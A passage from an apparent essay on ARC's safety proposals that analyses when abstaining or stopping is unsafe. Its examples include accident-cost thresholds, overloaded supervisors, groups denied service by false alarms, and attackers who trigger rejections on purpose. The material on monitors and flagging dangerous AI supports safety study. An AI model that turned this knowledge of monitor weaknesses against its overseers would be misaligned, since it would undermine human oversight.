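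This alternative needs a definition of catastrophe. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former ARC researcher, assumes access to a "catastrophe detector" that recognises the outcomes whose probability we want to estimate. If that detector is a learned model, it could also make mistakes on unfamiliar outcomes. The recent overview similarly calls for a mathematical function that scores outcomes, which its author considers the most neglected part of ARC's plans.

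### When stopping is unsafe

All of these proposals rely on caution, such as rejecting a batch, asking for help or cutting the power. A system that stops whenever it is uncertain can use an inaccurate detector as long as stopping is safe.

Suppose an accident costs £1,000,000 and an unnecessary stop costs £100 in lost production. If stopping never causes an accident, a robot should stop whenever the chance that acting will cause one exceeds 0.01%. A driverless car in the fast lane might face a 2% chance of an accident if it stops suddenly. With the same costs, it should stop only if the chance of an accident from driving on exceeds 2.01%. The robot can use a detector that raises many false alarms, but the car has to weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of driving on.

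The chance that stopping causes an accident can depend on the unfamiliar situation. A robot that freezes beside a conveyor belt is probably harmless, but one that freezes with its arm inside a new press may not be. To choose correctly whether to stop, the system would have to predict the effects of stopping in a situation it does not understand. ARC accepts that flagging a dangerous AI may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can supervise the system properly on the flagged inputs.

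Frequent stops cause problems even when each one is safe. If a robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 10% of them to a supervisor, the supervisor has 1,000 questions to answer, which takes nearly 17 hours at one minute each. The supervisor might start approving requests without looking, which would violate the theorem's assumption of a reliable mentor. Littlewood and Rushby also note that letting either of two channels shut a system down may cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

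The drawbacks may mainly affect particular people, such as Swahili speakers in the case of MOOD's false alarms. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where it would reject some groups much more often than others. Their example is commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because of their training data. Abstaining would prevent wrong answers but deny those people the service, so Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

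An attacker could also exploit a system's caution by deliberately causing it to stop. Rejectron partly protects against this, because if an attacker alters 5% of a batch, its classifier abstains on at most 5% plus $\epsilon^*$ of the batch, with high probability. An algorithm that may reject the whole batch has no such limit, so a few strange inputs could make it do so.

Engineers can sometimes make stopping safe by design. Brakes on the robot's arm could hold a heavy part in place when the power fails, and the factory could keep people out of the space below. These measures do not depend on recognising the new machine, although someone still has to check that the machine does not create a danger when the robot stops.
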